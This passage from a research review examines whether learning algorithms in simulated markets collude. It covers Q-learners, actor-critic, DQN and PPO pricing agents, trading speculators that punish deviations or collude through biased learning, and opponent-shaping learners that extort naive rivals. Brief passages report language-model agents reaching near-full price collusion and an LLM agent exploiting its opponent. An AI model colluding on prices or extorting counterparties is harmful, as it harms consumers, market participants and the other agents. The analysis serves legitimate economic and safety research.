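When both sellers had a cost of 1, they still colluded when their owners chose the policies. In one equilibrium, both owners chose policies that cooperated well but were easy to exploit, and gave them a high learning rate so that they could adapt quickly. The profit gain was about 0.7. In another equilibrium, owners randomised between such policies and more robust ones. The profit gain there was about 0.5, though it could exceed 0.8 when two policies that had trained together met again.

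Collusion was much weaker when one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. The lower-cost seller always chose a policy from the least cooperative group, since it had more to gain from undercutting. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain was still about 0.76 when costs differed by a factor of two, but those sellers couldn't choose their programs. Pessimistic starting estimates also reduced collusion, because they led owners to choose more robust policies that relied less on the rival's cooperation.

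In a separate set of games, owners chose among versions of UCB, the bandit algorithm that gives a bonus to prices it has rarely tried. These programs colluded more than the Q-learners did. A Q-learner with random starting estimates was a best reply to most of the UCB versions, but most trained Q-learners could exploit it. Because how well a program does can depend on its rival, it is hard to rank programs on a single scale of sophistication.

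Luo and colleagues found no credible threats (punishments that would be rational to carry out) between the trained policies they paired. They also ran similar games between language models. GPT5-mini had equilibria close to full collusion, while the smaller GPT5-nano mostly set the competitive price right away.

These results show that rational choice among programs doesn't always eliminate collusion. They don't contradict the finding that managers would abandon Q-learning for an actor-critic learner, because Luo and her co-authors didn't include an actor-critic learner among the options.

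### Complexity or direct policy learning

*Collusion by mistake* compares Q-learning, which cooperates, with three algorithms that don't, and those three differ from Q-learning in more than complexity. Exp3 is the clearest example because it has no memory and no neural network, so in those respects it is simpler than a Q-learner that remembers the last period. If Exp3 still competes, complexity can't be the only reason some algorithms cooperate and others don't.

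Abada and colleagues raise another possibility themselves, namely that the three algorithms compete because they learn a policy directly. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a memoryless Reinforce learner cooperates with probability x in a prisoner's dilemma, and let its preference for cooperation be ln(x/(1 − x)). In its standard form, the average change in this preference per round is

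step size × x(1 − x) × (payoff of cooperating − payoff of defecting)

with both payoffs measured against the rival's current behaviour. The last bracket is always negative, so the learner moves toward defection. A Q-learner may instead compare a recent estimate of cooperation with an old estimate of defection, which is how it gets stuck. Exp3 avoids the problem by giving more weight to the payoffs of actions it seldom takes.

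The formula also shows that a policy learner can be slow to leave cooperation. The factor x(1 − x) is about 0.01 at x = 0.99, compared with 0.25 at x = 0.5. The probability of cooperating therefore changes about 25 times more slowly for a learner that is almost certain to cooperate than for one that is equally likely to cooperate or not.

Shi and Zhang (2020) prove in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning In Cournot Games* that learners in a quantity-setting market converge to the Nash equilibrium if they adjust their policy in the direction that raises their payoff, and either demand is linear or there are only two firms. The market in *Collusion by mistake* has linear demand, so this result suggests that policy learners would compete there, however simple they are. But the proof is about the Cournot game itself, and learners that remember the last period can also learn strategies for the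 repeated game.

One way to separate the two explanations is to add a neural network to Q-learning without changing what it learns. According to Conjeaud, Matthias Hettich did this in 2021 and reached results similar to those of the 2020 pricing experiment, but faster. This supports the policy explanation, because a more complex learner that still learned values also colluded.

A third possible explanation is that the actor-critic learner explores differently. Abada and his co-authors theorize that poor exploration causes seeming collusion. Finding out which difference matters would require changing them one at a time.

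The policy explanation also has limits. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) tests several of the same algorithms in a market where firms at different levels of the supply chain, rather than competing sellers, profit from exploiting the same AI agent. The firms did more harm together than the sum of what each did alone. Learning a policy directly didn't remove this extra harm, which was 19.7 percentage points with Q-learning and 16.2 with actor-critic learners, and appeared in all 100 trials of each algorithm. The paper attributes it to shared incentives rather than punishment, so it is a different problem from high prices among rivals.

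Actor-critic learners can also collude with direct competitors. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) analyses such learners in a repeated Cournot market and finds that whether they learn the Nash equilibrium depends partly on what they observe. An earlier version of the paper describes a scheme in which they produce little in one situation and punish with high output in another, and gives conditions under which they learn this scheme with positive probability. Frick likewise found that a related algorithm, soft actor-critic, learned to punish in the standard pricing duopoly.

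## Faster learners in the standard pricing duopoly

Calvano and his co-authors suspected that better algorithms would learn to collude sooner than their Q-learners, which needed about a million periods. Frick tests this in the October 2026 version of his paper, using the same market and a neural-network learner called soft actor-critic. Sophistication here means learning speed, measured by the number of periods a learner needs before its behaviour settles.

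Learning speed matters because each period must be long enough for customers to react to a new price. If sellers change prices hourly, a million periods take 114 years and 50,000 take almost six years. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose over a couple of years after nearby competitors adopted pricing software. Q-learning seems far too slow to explain that rise.

### Why a table is slow

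A Q-learner updates only one of its 3,375 estimates per period, and only by a small step, because a large step would erase what it had learned. It would need 67,500 periods of random pricing to visit each estimate 20 times on average.

A seller can't learn to collude while its rival prices at random. That learning starts only once both sellers mostly charge the prices they rate highest, and they then rarely encounter most situations, so the whole process takes about a million periods. The table also treats prices as unrelated labels, so a good result at 1.70 doesn't change the estimate for 1.74, whereas in a neural network it would.

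### How soft actor-critic learns

One network, the actor, takes the last two prices and produces the mean and spread of a bell curve. The seller draws its next price from that curve, within a range of about 1.43 to 1.97. The other network, the critic, estimates the long-run value of charging a given price in a given situation.

After each period, the seller stores the old prices, its own new price, its profit and the resulting prices in a memory of up to 100,000 records. It then draws 128 records at random, adjusts the critic to fit them better and moves the actor toward prices to which the critic assigns higher values. Over 50,000 periods, the seller uses each record 128 times on average, whereas a Q-learner uses each experience once.

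The seller doesn't follow a fixed schedule for exploration. The actor instead maximises

estimated value − T × ln(probability density of the chosen price)

where the second term rewards variety and T, the temperature, sets its weight. The algorithm raises T when prices vary less than a target amount and lowers it when they vary more. The target applies to the average over all situations, so a seller can price almost predictably in familiar situations and experiment more in unfamiliar ones.

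Frick's sellers also maximise average profit per period instead of discounted profit. With a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour, profit earned a year from now would be worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ as much as the same profit today. Den Boer and his co-authors had objected that heavy discounting makes the gains from late collusion worthless to the firm. But averaging over an endless future ignores the profit a seller loses while learning.

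### What the sellers learned in 100 runs

Profits first fell toward the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 periods the profit gain ranged from 10 to 60 percent, with a mean of about 30 percent. It exceeded 50 percent in about one run in ten.

These numbers are modest. The Q-learners of 2020 reached 85 percent in the setting their designers studied most. Frick puts the profit gain from random pricing at 40 percent, because most of the allowed prices are above the competitive one. Two sellers with a profit gain of 30 percent both charge about 1.56 under the demand formula, which is less than a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

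Profits alone therefore can't show whether the sellers collude. To test whether sellers punish price cuts, Frick stopped the learning and forced one seller to cut its price for one period, as in the 2020 experiment. The forced price was the most profitable reply to the rival's last price. Frick counted the cut as unprofitable if the seller earned no more over 100 periods than it would have earned without it.

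| Periods of learning | Unprofitable deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 35–49% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 26–39% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 23–36% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 24–38% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 30–43% |

The share was highest after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. When prices are exactly competitive, a seller's most profitable reply is the price it already charges, so the forced deviation changes nothing and counts as unprofitable. Near that price, the possible gain is so small that a slight drop in the rival's price cancels it. A seller can therefore pass the test without charging a high price or facing any threat of retaliation.

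The later rise from 29 to 36 percent fits Frick's account that some sellers had learned to punish by then. But the intervals overlap, so the rise could be due to chance.

The 36 percent is also a share of individual deviations, two per run. A run is in equilibrium only if both sellers pass. That would happen in 36 percent of runs only if the two always passed or failed together, and in about 13 percent if their results were independent.

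Frick adds that the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. The gains are this small partly because the measure averages a one-period gain over many periods. When both sellers charge 1.56, the best cut raises profit by about 1 percent for one period, or 0.01 percent averaged over 100 periods, even if the rival never reacts. A seller that repeated the cut every period against such a rival would gain the full 1 percent.

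The price paths are better evidence. In the cases that passed, the rival cut its price for one period, and then both sellers raised their prices in small matching steps. Of the deviations in these cases, 83 percent remained unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices returned to the high level after small deviations but settled near the competitive price after large ones. So some sellers learned effective punishments within 50,000 periods, though the 36 percent figure probably overstates how many pairs kept prices high this way.

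Sellers that had learned to punish tended to keep doing so until their memory filled up with identical records. This bears on the earlier worry that punishments might fade if learners kept revising their estimates for rare situations. The stored records seem to preserve punishment, as outdated estimates do in a Q-learner's table, because the seller keeps training on old rounds in which somebody deviated. It may forget how to punish once those rounds are gone.

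With three sellers, the mean profit gain was about 25 percent, and 30 percent of runs passed the test. With four sellers, punishments took about 100,000 periods to deter a sizeable share of deviations.

### High prices in 5,000 periods

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which learns only from periods played with its current strategy. Its profit gain passed 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, far sooner than soft actor-critic's, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did.

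At a profit gain of 80 percent, either seller could cut its price from about 1.74 to about 1.59 and earn almost 8 percent more in every period. This is seeming collusion, produced by a much newer and faster algorithm than Q-learning. Abada and his co-authors would expect a more advanced learner to find the more profitable price, but this one didn't, at least not in that time.

### Other neural networks in the same market

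Deep Q-learning (DQN) replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network but still chooses among fifteen prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, Hettich (2021) used a network with about 1,650 adjustable numbers instead of the table's 3,375 estimates.

Prices began to rise after 20,000 periods, when the sellers were still choosing at random about 19 percent of the time. By 100,000 periods the profit gain was 63 percent, close to the 67 percent that Hettich's own Q-learners reached in a million periods. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both were nearly back at their old prices five periods later. The average strategy resembled win-stay lose-shift. Hettich reports averages over 50 runs, so it isn't clear how many pairs punished undercutting strongly enough to deter it.

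In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) ran each of these algorithms 50 times in the same duopoly and got nearly the opposite result for two of them.

| Learner | Study | Periods | Mean profit gain | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Frick | 50,000 | 0.30 | In some runs |
| Soft actor-critic | Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | 0.29 | Not tested |
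| DQN | Hettich | 100,000 | 0.63 | Yes, on average |
| DQN | Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| PPO, continuous prices | Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | −0.01 | Not tested |
| PPO, fifteen prices | Deng and colleagues | 200,000 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| PPO | Frick | about 5,000 | above 0.80 | No |
| Q-learning | Deng and colleagues | 2,000,000 | 0.65 | Not tested |

The two studies of soft actor-critic agree almost exactly. For DQN and PPO, one study found high prices and the other found competition. (A profit gain of 0.07 is no more than rounding to the price grid can produce.)

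How the researchers chose the settings may explain much of the DQN result. Hettich tried a range of learning rates and memory sizes and used values at which profit gains were comparable to those of Q-learning, which favours settings that allow collusion. With a small memory, his sellers priced near the competitive level. Deng and colleagues instead fixed one seller at the competitive price and picked the settings with which the other reached that price fastest. This favours quick responses to a rival that never changes its price.

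Hettich's sellers also maximised average profit, while those in the 2024 comparison maximised discounted profit, with a discount factor of 0.99. When Hettich tried discounting with DQN, the DQN seller's profits oscillated even against a rival that followed a fixed tit-for-tat rule.

Deng and his co-authors found higher profit gains in two other markets, partly because of how they measured competition. In one of these markets, production is free, the cheaper seller serves everyone, and prices run from 0 to 1. With fifteen prices, the lowest price above zero is about 0.07. If both sellers charge it, neither can gain by cutting its price to zero, so this is a Nash equilibrium, in which each seller earns about 27 percent of the monopoly profit. PPO had a mean profit gain of 0.27 in this market with fifteen prices, and they counted all 50 runs as collusion.

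In the other market, each seller can serve at most 0.6 units, and total demand is 1 minus the price. The study sets the competitive profit at zero. But a seller that charges 0.2 always sells at least 0.2 units, because its rival can't serve everyone, so it earns at least 0.04, or 32 percent of the monopoly profit, without any cooperation. PPO with continuous prices had a profit gain of 0.38, only slightly above this minimum. Q-learning (0.88) and soft actor-critic (0.62) earned much more.

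### When one seller learns faster

In all of these comparisons, a learner faced a copy of itself, but Hettich also paired DQN with Q-learning. Over 100,000 periods, DQN earned more than it would have under monopoly pricing, while the Q-learner earned about the competitive profit, because DQN undercut it and it adapted too slowly to respond. When the runs lasted a million periods, the Q-learner had time to learn to punish undercutting, and the two colluded about as much as two identical learners.

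*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng et al., 2025) found that neural-network learners quickly outperformed even Q-learners that had been trained beforehand. Pairing different neural-network algorithms, such as PPO and DQN, tended to make high prices less likely.

In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found a similar problem between two Q-learners whose exploration faded at different speeds. The one that explored for longer earned more because it could still adapt after its rival had stopped exploring. But two DQN sellers with the same setup and a memory of the last ten rounds reached high prices sooner than Q-learners did. A Q-learner's table would have to cover more than 10²³ situations to remember that much. Faster learning thus seems to help collusion mainly when both sellers learn faster.

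### What actor-critic learners need to remember

Possnig's theory points to a cause other than speed. His actor-critic learners set quantities, and each repeatedly moves its strategy a small step toward its estimated best reply, with some random noise. As the steps shrink, the process follows

rate of change of strategy = best reply to the rival's strategy − current strategy

Possnig proves that the learners have a positive probability of settling on an equilibrium if solutions of this equation return to it after a small disturbance, and zero probability if the solutions move away from it.

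In the earlier quantity example, the best reply to an output of q is 6 − q/2. If the rival makes 4.2 units instead of the Nash quantity of 4, the best reply is 3.9, and the best reply to that is 4.05. Each reply is half as far from 4 as the output it answers, so learners without memory can settle on the Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose the learners remember one of two states, A or B. If the state only records whether the last price was high or low, the Nash equilibrium remains stable. Under Possnig's other rule, a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged.

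Under this rule, suppose a firm's rival produces slightly less in state A than in state B. State A is then more profitable for the firm. It needs a high price to stay in A, so it also produces less there, and it needs a low price to leave B, so it produces more there. The small difference in output between the states grows, and if this effect is strong enough, the learners can't settle on the Nash equilibrium. Under further conditions, they can settle on low output in A and high output in B. This resembles win-stay lose-shift, because a low price in A starts a price war in B, and a low price in B ends it.

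*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that broad classes of learners with limited memory can reach a wide range of outcomes. However, Frick notes that Possnig's proofs don't cover soft actor-critic, which uses large networks, random strategies and average profit.

### Why the quantity-setting experiment came out differently

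Abada and colleagues found that actor-critic learners did not sustain the cooperation that Q-learners reached. This result conflicts less with Frick's than it seems to, because actor-critic learners cooperated less than Q-learners in both markets. In the pricing duopoly, their mean profit gain was about 0.3, compared with 0.65 to 0.85 for Q-learners. Frick's learners colluded sooner, but not more. It is still unclear why some of them learned to punish at all.

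The most plausible reason is the difference between the two markets. In the quantity example, a firm whose rival expands from 3 units to 4 does best to cut its own output from 4.5 to 4, which rewards the rival. To punish the rival, the firm has to give up some current profit. In the pricing duopoly, the most profitable reply to a lower price is to lower one's own price, so even a seller that cares only about the current period punishes its rival a little. A learner can start from that reply and cut its price further.

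What the learners observe may also matter. The firms in the quantity experiment saw the market price, and in Possnig's model the Nash equilibrium remains stable when firms keep a record of only the last price. Sellers in the pricing duopoly see both prices, so they can respond differently to a round in which one seller undercut the other than to a round in which both prices were low.

The set of allowed prices can explain high profits but not punishments. Sellers in Frick's experiment can't charge less than 1.43, so even a pair that learned nothing would have a profit gain of 40 percent. Exploration is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two experiments, because the actor-critic learners in both adjusted how much they explored. It could help explain why the learners in both experiments differ from Q-learners.

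Run length might explain the PPO results, since PPO could price high after 5,000 periods and compete after 200,000. It doesn't explain the soft actor-critic results, because that algorithm's profit gain was the same after 50,000 periods as after 200,000. The studies also used different measures. Abada and his co-authors also judged programs by how they did against Q-learners, and Hettich's mixed pairs show that such a contest can look like exploitation after 100,000 periods and like collusion after a million.

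To decide between these explanations, researchers could run one actor-critic algorithm, with settings fixed in advance, in two versions of the same market, one where sellers choose prices and one where they choose quantities. In each version, some learners would see only the last market outcome and others would see what each rival did. The allowed actions should extend equally far on both sides of the Nash equilibrium, so that random play doesn't look like collusion. Q-learners would play the same games. Researchers would then calculate the best reply to every final strategy instead of testing a single forced deviation.

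If punishments appeared only when sellers chose prices, the market would be the cause. If they appeared in both markets but only among learners that saw each rival's action, Possnig's explanation would fit better. If they appeared in neither, the punishments in Frick's runs would probably depend on his particular settings. An easier first step would be to run DQN in one program, once with Hettich's settings and once with those of Deng and colleagues, since the two studies used the same demand curve and the same number of prices.

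## Trading algorithms: high profits from threats and from biased learning

Researchers studying the pricing duopoly still argue about whether threats or mistakes kept prices high. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both causes in a simulated securities market. The same Q-learners earned high profits through threats when the market was quiet and through mistakes when it was noisy. In this section, a more sophisticated trader is one that remembers more, judges noisy results more accurately or plans ahead.

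### A market where restraint pays

Each round, traders buy and sell a new asset with a random value that averages 1. Two informed speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy more the cheaper it is. A market maker sees the total orders from the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets a higher price when the total is higher.

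In the main version, each extra unit ordered raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 2. Both speculators want to buy, but each unit that one of them buys makes the asset more expensive for both. Without noise, the model gives these results:

| Each speculator orders | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|
| 125 (cartel) | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| 146 | 1.58 | 60.8 |
| 167 (Nash) | 1.67 | 55.6 |

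A supra-competitive outcome here means the speculators trade less aggressively on what they know, so each earns more. The price then stays further from the true value, which makes it less informative for everyone else.

This is the quantity-setting game with orders in place of output. As in the earlier example, a cartel earns only 12.5 percent more than competing traders do, so even a high profit gain means a modest increase in profit.

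Each Q-learner chooses among fifteen order sizes based on the asset's current value and the last round's price and value, which gives it 46,500 estimates to learn. Exploration fades so slowly that each Q-learner makes about 20 million random choices, or roughly 430 per estimate. Runs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle.

### Threats in a quiet market

When the typical noise order was only 0.1 units, the average profit gain was about 0.75, which meant profits about 10 percent above the Nash equilibrium. The speculators can't see each other's orders, but they can compare the last price with the last value. If the price moved too far, somebody probably traded aggressively.

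Dou and colleagues explain how the learners come to use this information. Aggressive orders do well against a rival that chooses at random, so both learners trade aggressively when exploration fades. They then earn little, and their estimates for aggressive orders fall. They learn from occasional experiments that cautious orders earn more after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Once both are cautious, they keep producing such rounds. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still has the higher estimate, so the learners return to it, which works as a punishment.

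When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a round, it gained and its rival lost. In the next round both traded aggressively and both earned less than usual. The profit gain fell to zero when the speculators could no longer remember the last price, and it also fell when they were less patient. The result therefore passes both tests that Calvano and his co-authors proposed for genuine collusion.

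A single round at the Nash outcome is enough to deter these speculators from deviating, because they stopped short of a full cartel. Their profit gain of 0.75 corresponds to orders of about 146 in the table. The best deviation from there earns about 2 extra, and one round at the Nash outcome costs about 5. Punishment seemed hard to learn in a quantity-setting market because one such round doesn't deter a firm from leaving a full cartel.

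Noise traders can also set off a punishment by accident, since the speculators react only to the price. In one test, an unexpected noise order equal to 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order caused no reaction, while orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all caused similar bursts of aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the speculators use a trigger price. But the smallest order may have caused no reaction just because the speculators' price grid is coarse, so such a small change would rarely register.

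### Bad luck in a noisy market

When the typical noise order is 100 units, it moves the price by 0.2, while the best deviation from orders of 146 moves it by only about 0.06. A speculator can therefore learn little from the last price about what its rival did. When the researchers forced one speculator to deviate in this market, the other didn't react. Yet each speculator earned about 54 per round, as in the quiet market, compared with about 49 in the Nash equilibrium.

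This happens because the learners respond differently to good and bad luck. Suppose the asset is again worth 2 and the rival orders 125. The learner earns 62.5 on average if it also orders 125, and 69.4 if it orders 167. If noise traders happen to buy 100 units in the same round, the larger order earns only 36.1. With an exaggerated learning rate of 0.5 and no weight on the future, the learner's estimate of what the larger order earns falls from 69.4 to 52.8. The learner then switches to 125 and stops collecting evidence about 167.

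If noise traders sell 100 units instead, the larger order earns 102.8 and the learner's estimate for it rises to 86.1. The learner then keeps placing that order, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. The learner therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

The smaller order has the same asymmetry, but the same noise changes its profit by only 25 instead of 33, so the learner is less likely to abandon it. At the study's learning rate of 0.01, the learner abandons an order only after a run of bad luck, not after one bad round. The learners therefore act as if they disliked risk, although nobody programmed them to.

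Dou and colleagues call the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and through "artificial stupidity". They differ in how they respond to changes in the market:

| | Threats | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of high profits when a typical noise order is | below about 3 units | above about 20 units |
| Effect of more noise on profits | lowers them | raises them |
| Effect of more patience | raises them | hardly any |
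| Effect of many more speculators | lowers them | lowers them |

Profits are lowest at intermediate noise levels, where Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the outcome as not collusive.

By the definition used so far, the biased-learning route is seeming collusion. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be collusion as Calvano and his co-authors use the term, but they include it because it harms the market in much the same way. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word for both routes, because colluding means having a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement. That objection to the word is fair, but the two routes still differ, because one relies on threats and the other on mistakes in learning.

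According to Dou and colleagues, threats also require that prices not be too efficient. In an efficient market, the price is the best estimate of the asset's value that the market maker can form from the orders. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, so prices reveal too little about their orders for a threat to work. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can't sustain threats in such a market, however little noise there is.

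The simulations are weaker evidence for this condition. To make the market more efficient, the researchers cut the uninformed investors' sensitivity to the price from 500 to 5. The learners then relied on bias at both noise levels tested. But the pricing formula still gives the market maker's estimate of the asset's value a weight of only 0.4 percent. The new market is almost a copy of the old one at a hundredth of the size, so a noise order of 0.1 units matters as much as one of 10 units did before. This increase in noise relative to the speculators' orders could by itself explain why the learners relied on bias.

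### What better learners would do

When Dou and colleagues let the learners remember past orders or a longer history of prices and values, collusion through threats became stronger and profits rose.

The bias should shrink as learners get better at judging luck. For example, a lower learning rate gives each unlucky round less weight, but it also slows learning. The researchers varied the learning rate and how fast exploration fades, and also tried learners that chose their own learning rate. Both kinds of collusion persisted over a broad range of settings. The researchers conclude that the bias is a general feature of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

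This conclusion goes further than the experiments, because all the speculators were Q-learners that updated only their estimate for the order they had placed. Synchronous updating, which revises the estimates for all possible orders each round, should remove the asymmetry, because the estimates for large orders would keep changing after a bad round. A speculator already observes the price and the asset's value each round, so to calculate what other orders would have earned, it would only need the amount each unit moves the price. Dou and colleagues left out synchronous learners because such learners need a correct model of the market, and they left neural-network learners to future work.

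If better learners did lose the bias, their profits could rise in a quiet market and fall in a noisy one. In a quiet market, they could still use threats, and a better memory would help them do so. In a noisy market, threats don't work even for fully rational traders, so learners without the bias should compete.

Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the learners' memory or complexity may deter threats but make the bias worse. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market of naive traders can still work well if their errors are independent and so cancel out, but that agents with similar training data or the same underlying model may make the same errors.

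### Market makers that stop undercutting

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, use the learning algorithms as market makers instead. Two dealers quote a price to each of a million clients. Each client wants to buy one share, which is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. A client's valuation is this value plus a random personal amount, so clients buy more often when the share is worth 4. A dealer that charged the average value of 2 would therefore lose money, and the competitive price is 2.68.

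The dealers are memoryless Q-learners that give no weight to the future, which rules out threats. Prices fell at first, then leveled off at an average of 4.97. They ended above the competitive level in all 1,000 runs.

At a shared price of 5, each dealer earns 0.30 per client on average. A dealer that undercut to 4.90 would earn 0.59 on average, but its profit would vary widely from client to client. Under the model's assumptions, about 70 percent of clients refuse to buy at 4.90, so the dealer earns nothing from them. About 21 percent buy a share worth 4, which earns the dealer 0.90, and the other 8 percent buy a worthless share, which earns it 4.90. With this much variation, a dealer needs many experiments to detect the average gain of 0.29, and it tries each price at random only about 90 times.

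Noisier profits therefore led to higher prices, as they did for the speculators in the noisy market. Among the UCB sellers described earlier, noise lowered prices, because their high prices depended on both sellers having nearly identical records.

Here the researchers did test better learning directly, and prices ended closer to the competitive level when exploration faded more slowly. This supports the view that better learning removes apparent collusion, at least for dealers that can't remember. But full competition may take far longer to reach than any market allows. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the same research, says the algorithms could need data from billions of trades.

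The dealers' owners also have little reason to improve the dealers' learning. When Colliard and colleagues let the owners choose the learning and exploration settings, each found the original ones optimal. A dealer that explores for longer earns more for a while by undercutting its rival, but it loses money on bad experiments, and the rival eventually lowers its price too.

With more dealers, prices were closer to the competitive level, because undercutting is then more profitable and the gain is easier to detect. Smaller price steps, which regulators use to encourage competition, could raise prices, because the dealers then have more prices to try and try each one less often.

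### Traders that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up study of speculators that anticipate how their current trades will change the market later. Goldstein, a co-author, calls this planning, or "coupled Q-learning", as opposed to "reactive Q-learning".

The new market contains feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Speculators can exploit them by buying together after good news, which pushes the price above the asset's value, and then selling together. Collusion here starts with trading more aggressively, whereas in the earlier study it meant trading less aggressively.

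Such a plan is harder to sustain than ordinary restraint. Once the price is far too high, the speculators no longer have a reason to stick to the plan, since each gains by selling before the others do. But if no large bubble forms, they can do little to punish one that didn't join in.

The planning algorithms overcame both problems without communicating, by learning more complicated rules that react when prices cross certain levels. When feedback trading was strong, the algorithms learned to create bubbles and profit from them. According to Goldstein, reactive Q-learners behaved differently.

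Planning therefore made a new kind of coordination possible, which supports the view that more capable learners collude more. Restraint makes prices less informative and trading more expensive, whereas coordinated bubbles make prices more volatile and expose the market to sudden crashes.

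## Learners that anticipate how their opponents learn

The planning traders anticipated how their own trades would move the market. An agent can also anticipate how its actions will change what another agent learns, and choose actions that lead the other to behave in its favour. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In this section, a more sophisticated agent is one that accounts for this influence.

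### One more term in the learning rule

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learner that anticipates how its opponent learns. It plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remembers one round, so its strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

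Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, and V1 and V2 their expected long-run payoffs. An ordinary gradient learner, which this literature calls naive, changes its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, as if the other agent's strategy were fixed:

change in θ1 = δ × ∂V1/∂θ1

where δ is the step size. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take such a step too, of size η, and tries to raise the payoff it will get afterwards. This adds a second term:

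change in θ1 = δ × ∂V1/∂θ1 + δη × (∂V1/∂θ2) × (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

The factor ∂V1/∂θ2 measures how much the first agent gains when the second changes its strategy. The last factor measures how the first agent's strategy affects the direction in which the second learns. The added term therefore favors changes to the first agent's strategy that steer the second agent's next update to the first agent's benefit.

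Take the pool game with g = 1.8. Suppose Alice's agent cooperates with probability x after Bob's has cooperated, and never after Bob's has defected. Bob's agent cooperates with probability y whatever happened before. Their average payoffs are

Alice: 2 − 0.2xy + 1.8y

Bob: 2 − 0.2y + 1.8xy

Ordinary learning lowers x because Alice's agent loses 0.2 each time it returns a favour. Bob's agent gains by cooperating only if x is above 1/9, so it learns to defect once x has fallen below that.

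When x and y are both 0.5, the ordinary term is −0.1 and the added term is η × 1.7 × 1.8, or 3.06η. If η is above about 0.03, the added term outweighs the ordinary one, so Alice's agent returns more favours, which teaches Bob's agent to cooperate.

Without memory, the added term would be zero in this game, because Alice's agent could not change how much Bob's gains by defecting.

### What pairs of learners reached

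In the experiments, each agent got −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting almost constantly, with an average of −1.98. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, and their strategies matched tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the terms from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

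An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat gains 1 and then loses 2 when the other agent retaliates, which lowers its total discounted payoff at the experiment's discount factor of 0.96. This cooperation is therefore not the kind of mistake that sustains seeming collusion.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different learners with each other, including a second-order learner that assumes its opponent is a LOLA agent. The table gives the payoff per round to the agent in each row.

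| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

LOLA earns more than a naive learner would against every opponent, so an owner would want to switch to it. Both owners also do better if both switch, unlike in the choice between Q-learning and Exp3, which Den Boer and his co-authors found to be a prisoner's dilemma. The second-order learner gains nothing from its extra level of reasoning.

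These agents could read each other's parameters, which competing firms would normally keep secret. In a harder game, two neural-network agents collected coloured coins, and each lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. Naive agents took coins of either colour. About 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, but the share fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer each other's strategy from past moves.

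### Extorting a naive learner

A naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, but LOLA gets more of the gain. An agent that looks further ahead can take nearly all of the gain. In the pool game, once Bob's agent has learned to cooperate all the time, Alice's agent can lower x to 0.12, just above 1/9. Cooperating is still slightly better for Bob's agent, so it keeps cooperating. Alice's agent then earns 3.78 per round and Bob's earns 2.02.

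William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012 and called them extortion. The victim earns more by cooperating more, but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, a learner that chooses its strategies to maximise its payoff over many of its opponent's updates. It looks further ahead than LOLA, and it continually exploited naive learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), M-FOS discovered extortion by itself.

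Exploited opponents can also end up worse off than under mutual defection. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent was trained to shape others, and its opponent earned only 0.1 per round in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When both agents expect the other to give way

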